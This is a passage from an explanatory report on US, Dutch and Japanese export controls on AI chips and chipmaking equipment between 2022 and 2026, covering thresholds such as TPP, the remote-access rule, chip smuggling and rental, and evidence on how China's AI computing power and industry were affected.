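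Exporters of chips just below these limits only had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to respond. This rule covered data-centre chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density between 3.2 and 5.92. It also covered the most powerful gaming chips, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090.

The A800 and H800 now needed full licences, and Nvidia responded with the H20. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Preps More Hopper AI GPUs for Chinese Market*, a hardware news report from November 2023, listed it at 296 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that doubles the nominal speed by skipping zeros. TPP excludes sparsity, which halves the figure to 148, so the H20's TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368.

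| Chip | TPP | Performance density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Exempt (slower links) | Licence |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | Exempt (slower links) | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Exempt (too little computing power) | Exempt |

The H20's TPP was 32 points below 2,400, the level at which a chip of its density would have required a notification. BIS had designed the density test to catch small, efficient chips, but Nvidia put less than a sixth of the H100's computing power on a piece of silicon the same size. It also gave the chip 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4,000 GB/s. The new formula did not count memory, although fast memory is especially useful for running AI models after training.

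The 2023 rule also extended the chip controls to 43 more countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, to stop chips from reaching China through them. For the first time, BIS based a control on where a buyer was headquartered. An exporter needed a licence to sell an H100 to a Tencent subsidiary in Germany, for example, even though a German company could buy one freely. But Tencent could still rent the same chips from a cloud company based in a country without such restrictions.

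### Dutch and Japanese equipment controls

Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September, with a grace period until 1 January 2024. They applied to the more advanced ArF immersion lithography machines, which US rules had not covered in 2020.

The Dutch and US governments disagreed about which lithography machines to restrict. Both used dedicated chuck overlay, a measure of how precisely a machine lines up one exposure with the next. Fabs without EUV machines need this precision because they print fine patterns in several passes that must align. The Dutch government restricted machines accurate to 1.5 nm or better, starting with ASML's 2018 model, the NXT:2000i. In October 2023 BIS extended US controls to machines accurate to 2.4 nm, including the older NXT:1970Ci, but only if they were for advanced fabs.

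To control these Dutch machines, BIS removed an exemption for foreign goods with little American content. It claimed jurisdiction over the machines even if they had no American content, but exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls. In September 2024 the Dutch government began requiring its own export licenses for the older machines.

Limits on lithography affect AI chips more than phone chips. Rhodium Group showed this with a simplified example. A wafer holds about 600 of the processors Apple used in the iPhone 11, or 66 A100s. If 20 random defects each ruin one chip, 97 percent of the phone processors will work, but only 70 percent of the A100s will. Printing in several passes adds chances for error. A fab can therefore make phone chips in volume on older machines and still struggle to make AI chips at a reasonable cost.

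### High-bandwidth memory, foundries and worldwide licences

By the end of 2023, Chinese companies needed licences for the best foreign AI chips and for the equipment to make their own. They could still buy high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside the processor in most AI chips. A company that could make a good processor could add imported memory to it. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this memory, along with more chipmaking equipment, and wrote new foreign direct product rules to hold back Chinese production of advanced chips.

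In January 2025 BIS tightened the rules for foundries, the fabs that make chips designed by other companies. Since 2022 foundries had had to avoid making controlled chips for Chinese customers, but they could not calculate TPP or density from a design file and relied largely on what the customer told them. In 2023 BIS had told them to investigate designs with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. In the new rule, BIS reversed the burden of proof by presuming that an advanced logic chip was a restricted data-centre chip unless its designer was on an approved or authorised list or the companies making and packaging it could show otherwise.

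The AI Diffusion Rule, also from January 2025, was much broader. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), it required licences for AI chips worldwide, with exceptions for some buyers. It also controlled the weights of closed AI models, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Weights had become a way around the chip controls, since a company that obtains them can run a model without the computing power needed to train it. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

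### Reversals in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence, which stopped sales. In May it announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. In July it said it would grant the H20 licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the licensed sales.

In December 2025 President Trump said that he would also allow sales of the H200, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 has more and faster memory than the H100 but the same computing power, so its TPP is more than six times that of the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the change into effect in January. Exporters still need a licence, but BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory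 bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and the sale meets certain conditions. The TPP limit is more than four times the level that had triggered a presumption of denial since 2023. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on Chinese-owned subsidiaries, which its headquarters test had covered since 2023.

Members of Congress proposed tighter rules. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have a way to verify their location. In October 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its defence bill. The act would give American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but negotiators dropped it from the final version of the bill. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export control law to computing power rented over the internet.

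### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) directly addressed rented computing power in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Khan had proposed in 2021 that some cloud services be licensed. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's term for AI, says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

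The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule's licence requirement applies to the chips and not to the rental contract. Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each.

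The requirement also applies to chips already abroad. A data centre operator in a third country needs a licence to start serving Chinese customers above the limit, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

BIS adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, to prevent operators from splitting a large service into small ones. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected data centres. That would be of limited use for training one large model, which needs fast links between chips, but it would work for running many copies of a finished model.

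The rule also requires licences for AI chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. It exempts qualifying American-owned buyers in these countries if the exporter reports the sale. It also leaves foundries fewer ways to overcome the presumption that an advanced chip is restricted when the chip's designer lacks approved or authorised status.

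BIS formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the controls on model weights. It kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so those made abroad with American technology remain under US jurisdiction wherever they are sold.

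## Whether the controls have worked, 2022–2026

Supporters and critics of the US controls often reach opposite conclusions because they measure different things, such as how many AI chips China can make, its total computing power, the quality of its AI models, its military use of AI, or the cost to American firms. China can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, while the United States would still own far more chips, and better ones.

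### China's output of AI chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and it increasingly relies on SMIC to make them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips. The group based its estimate on Huawei's supply of high-bandwidth memory, which it considers the main bottleneck. For 2026, it expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia.

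Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The Ascend 950, its flagship, has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same nominal computing power), and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei therefore produces less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the upper end of Epoch AI's range.

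Even this output depends partly on foreign memory, as Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026 shows.

| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

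BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory more than two years after it restricted AI chips, and Chinese firms used the time to stockpile over 10 million stacks. Epoch AI expects them to use up this stockpile in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Without EUV machines, SMIC has to print its most advanced chips in several passes. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's newest chips. The extra passes also add defects, which are a particular problem for large chips. In the simplest model, the share of working chips is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the chip's area. Huawei's previous flagship contained two processor dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 mm² each, and the Ascend 950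 has two of about 400 mm². If half of the larger dies worked, 66 percent of the smaller ones would under this model. Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank the dies for this reason.

Two of CSET's forecasts look sound so far. Khan reported that China would not have commercial EUV machines before 2031, and Epoch AI also expects none until after 2030. Khan and Flynn thought the Dutch EUV ban would hold Chinese fabs at 7 nm, and Epoch AI classes SMIC's current and next processes as equivalent to 5–7 nm. The forecast that Chinese fabs would fall back to 90 nm remains untested, because the three governments never cut off all the equipment it assumed they would. The October 2022 rules have been less successful, since SMIC now mass-produces chips well past their 16 nm threshold.

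### Total computing power

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to estimate how much heat the visible cooling units could remove, and from that how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's sales over time to infer which chips filled the buildings. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

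ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China as a whole has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely. At the rate Epoch AI expects for 2026, Nvidia would produce that much computing power in a little over six weeks. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the United States has about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and China about 15 percent.

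China trails the United States by less in data centres than in AI computing power. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities with a total capacity of over 24 gigawatts (GW), compared with 56 GW in the United States. China therefore has more than 40 percent of the American data-centre capacity but only about a fifth of the AI computing power. A shortage of chips is a more likely explanation for that difference than a shortage of buildings or electricity, as one would expect if the controls were working.

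### Smuggled and rented chips

China would have considerably less computing power if companies had fully complied with the controls. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips used remotely probably make up almost half of China's computing power.

Estimates of smuggling vary with the method. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI built a database of smuggling allegations, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, a quarter of the computing power China had legally imported or made itself. The research group C4ADS (2026) traced only 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, but it searched a small set of trade records and counted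 only chips named in the documents.

The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) repeats the firm's November claim that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips. That would equal Huawei's output for 2026, and most of the smuggled chips would be more powerful than Huawei's.

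Much of the SemiAnalysis data is private, but SemiAnalysis also cites public trade statistics. The value of servers that China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records as exports to China. China records where goods were made, whereas Taiwan records where it ships them, so servers that travel through Malaysia appear only in the Chinese figures. Some of these are ordinary servers that need no licence. But shipments through Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which suggests that many contain AI chips. Nanos and colleagues value the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would buy about 220,000 chips. The public statistics are good evidence of large-scale smuggling, but they account for only a small part of the 1.5 GW.

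Individual cases are also hard to settle. According to Grunewald, the Singapore company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, and Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them in an audit. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes four federal cases since 2025 that involve shell companies and false paperwork. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment that alleges three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro deceived inspectors. Prosecutors say the men had already shipped the real servers to China, so they set up non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local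 law firm. As in the Toshiba case, the rules already covered the goods, and the alleged offenders relied on deception. BIS has a relatively small budget and outdated technology for detecting it.

Renting restricted chips abroad was generally legal before the remote-access rule of November 2026. Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) reports that Chinese engineers also carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and trained models on rented Nvidia servers there. The total rented is unknown because cloud providers do not publish it, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*

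### The quality of Chinese AI models

Critics of the controls often cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek built R1 and its predecessor V3 with Nvidia's H800. That chip was almost as good as the H100 and exempt from the 2022 rules, so DeepSeek's success is better evidence of a gap in those rules than of what a company can do without good chips.

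Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips, failed even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier than training one, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) describes Chinese models running on chips from Huawei and Cambricon. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a later claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese companies can now train large models without Nvidia.

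By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. This gap is much smaller than the gap in computing power, partly because matching existing abilities takes fewer resources than developing them first. Chip controls do not prevent a developer from training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, which saves some of the work of developing the same abilities independently.

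Scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue that efficiency gains have eroded the American advantage, citing Tencent's use of H20s for its Hunyuan-Large model. Jin and colleagues looked for a wider response in software repositories on GitHub. Around major US policy announcements, copying of Chinese language-model projects rose by 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that save computing power. The study cannot establish that the controls caused these changes, since the Chinese government was promoting open-source AI over the same period.

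Efficiency gains also help whoever has more chips. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, a company with ten times as many chips can still do ten times as much training. American developers can learn from Chinese methods too, because many Chinese companies release their models openly. This reply is persuasive about who will have the most capable model, but less so about tasks that need only a fixed level of ability, since greater efficiency makes these possible for a country with few chips.

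### Military use

Many military tasks may be of that kind, and the US government justified the controls partly by China's military use of AI. But outsiders cannot easily measure that use. They can sometimes trace a chip to a buyer with military links. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), for example, cites an Australian database of Chinese universities involved in defence research. Such links do not show how the buyer used the chip.

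The size of China's computing gap is also a poor measure of how short of chips its military is. If the Chinese military needed 1 percent of the country's AI computing power, in line with Khan's figure for the US Defense Department, it would need about 28,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than a tenth of the amount Epoch AI's database lists as diverted. The controls could therefore hold back China's AI industry considerably without depriving its military of chips.

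### Costs to American and Chinese firms

When the Trump administration required licences for the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) measures costs across many companies. It compares American firms whose Chinese customers BIS had added to its restricted lists with unaffected firms of similar size in the same industry. The affected suppliers' share prices showed an abnormal fall of 2.5 percent after the announcements, an average loss of $857 million per firm and $130 billion in total, which implies about 150 firms. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, and they did not find replacement customers in the next three years. Most of this evidence concerns restrictions on individual Chinese companies, so it does not measure the cost of the countrywide chip controls.

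CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* looked at research spending, patents and earnings calls at 30 American and allied chip firms and found no substantial harm. The two results are compatible. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant fall in capital spending either, so firms may have absorbed the losses without cutting long-term investment. Nvidia could afford to, since its quarterly data-centre revenue rose from $3.3 billion in early 2023 to $48.4 billion in late 2025, according to Futurum's *Escape Velocity* (2026). ITIF, a technology policy think tank, gives a larger estimate of $77 billion in lost American chip sales, but its model assumes a complete break with the Chinese market.

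Chinese firms lost proportionally more. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compared companies on BIS's Entity List with unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024, taking account of when each was listed. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent and employment by 33 percent, but did not significantly affect solvency. The true losses may be smaller, because the data do not show whether listed firms moved business to new, unlisted companies.

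### Whether the controls sped up substitution

Flynn had warned that a chip ban would send money to Chinese chipmakers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a similar case in an April 2026 interview that Futurum quotes. He said policy had already driven American telecommunications firms out of most of the world, and that the United States should not concede the Chinese chip market too. Huang left Nvidia on 12 November 2026, days after the company began investigating his relationship with a Megaspeed executive. He returned as president and chief executive on 23 November, according to Dennis.

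There is good evidence that export controls encourage research in the target country. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared products restricted by a 2007 US rule on sales of dual-use goods to China with similar products that the rule narrowly left out. Affected Chinese firms raised research spending by 49 percent and patenting by 41 percent. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (CSIS) argues that the recent controls have made China's push for self-sufficiency more urgent and better coordinated. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60 percent, according to *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* (Tom's Hardware).

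But China was already subsidising its chipmakers heavily before the 2022 rules, and it continued to pursue self-sufficiency when Washington relaxed them. After the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Chinese companies were told to stop ordering Nvidia's chips. More customers also do little for a chipmaker that cannot increase production. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. The ban gave Huawei customers, but the shortage of memory and advanced equipment limits how many it can serve, which supports Flynn's view that machines matter more than chips. The extra revenue could still help Chinese firms overcome that shortage in the longer term.

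### The dispute over selling chips to China

Huawei's shortage also weakens the argument that American sales would keep China dependent. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales would mostly add to China's computing power and take little business from Huawei. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

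Opponents of the sales add that American companies would lose chips. According to IFP, Nvidia's H200 and its newer Blackwell chips both use TSMC's 4 nm process, so they can compete for the same production capacity. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that each H200 made for China could deprive American buyers of 1.7 times as much computing performance in Blackwell B200s. This applies only while supply is short, because Nvidia could make both chips if it had spare capacity.

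So far the dispute has been mostly about potential sales. IFP estimated that the January 2026 rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, but Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November.

### Rare earths and retaliation

China's control of raw materials has already influenced US policy. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States had to resume Nvidia's sales to China to restart Chinese shipments of critical materials. Khan had considered drastic retaliation unlikely, but if Lutnick's account is right, China won a concession on chips by withholding materials.

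China's restrictions also hurt China, because they encourage substitution just as American ones do. Albertson and colleagues cite research finding that after China restricted rare earths in 2010, innovation and exports surged outside China in the industries that depend on these materials. But China can use the same threat again until enough new mines and refineries open elsewhere.
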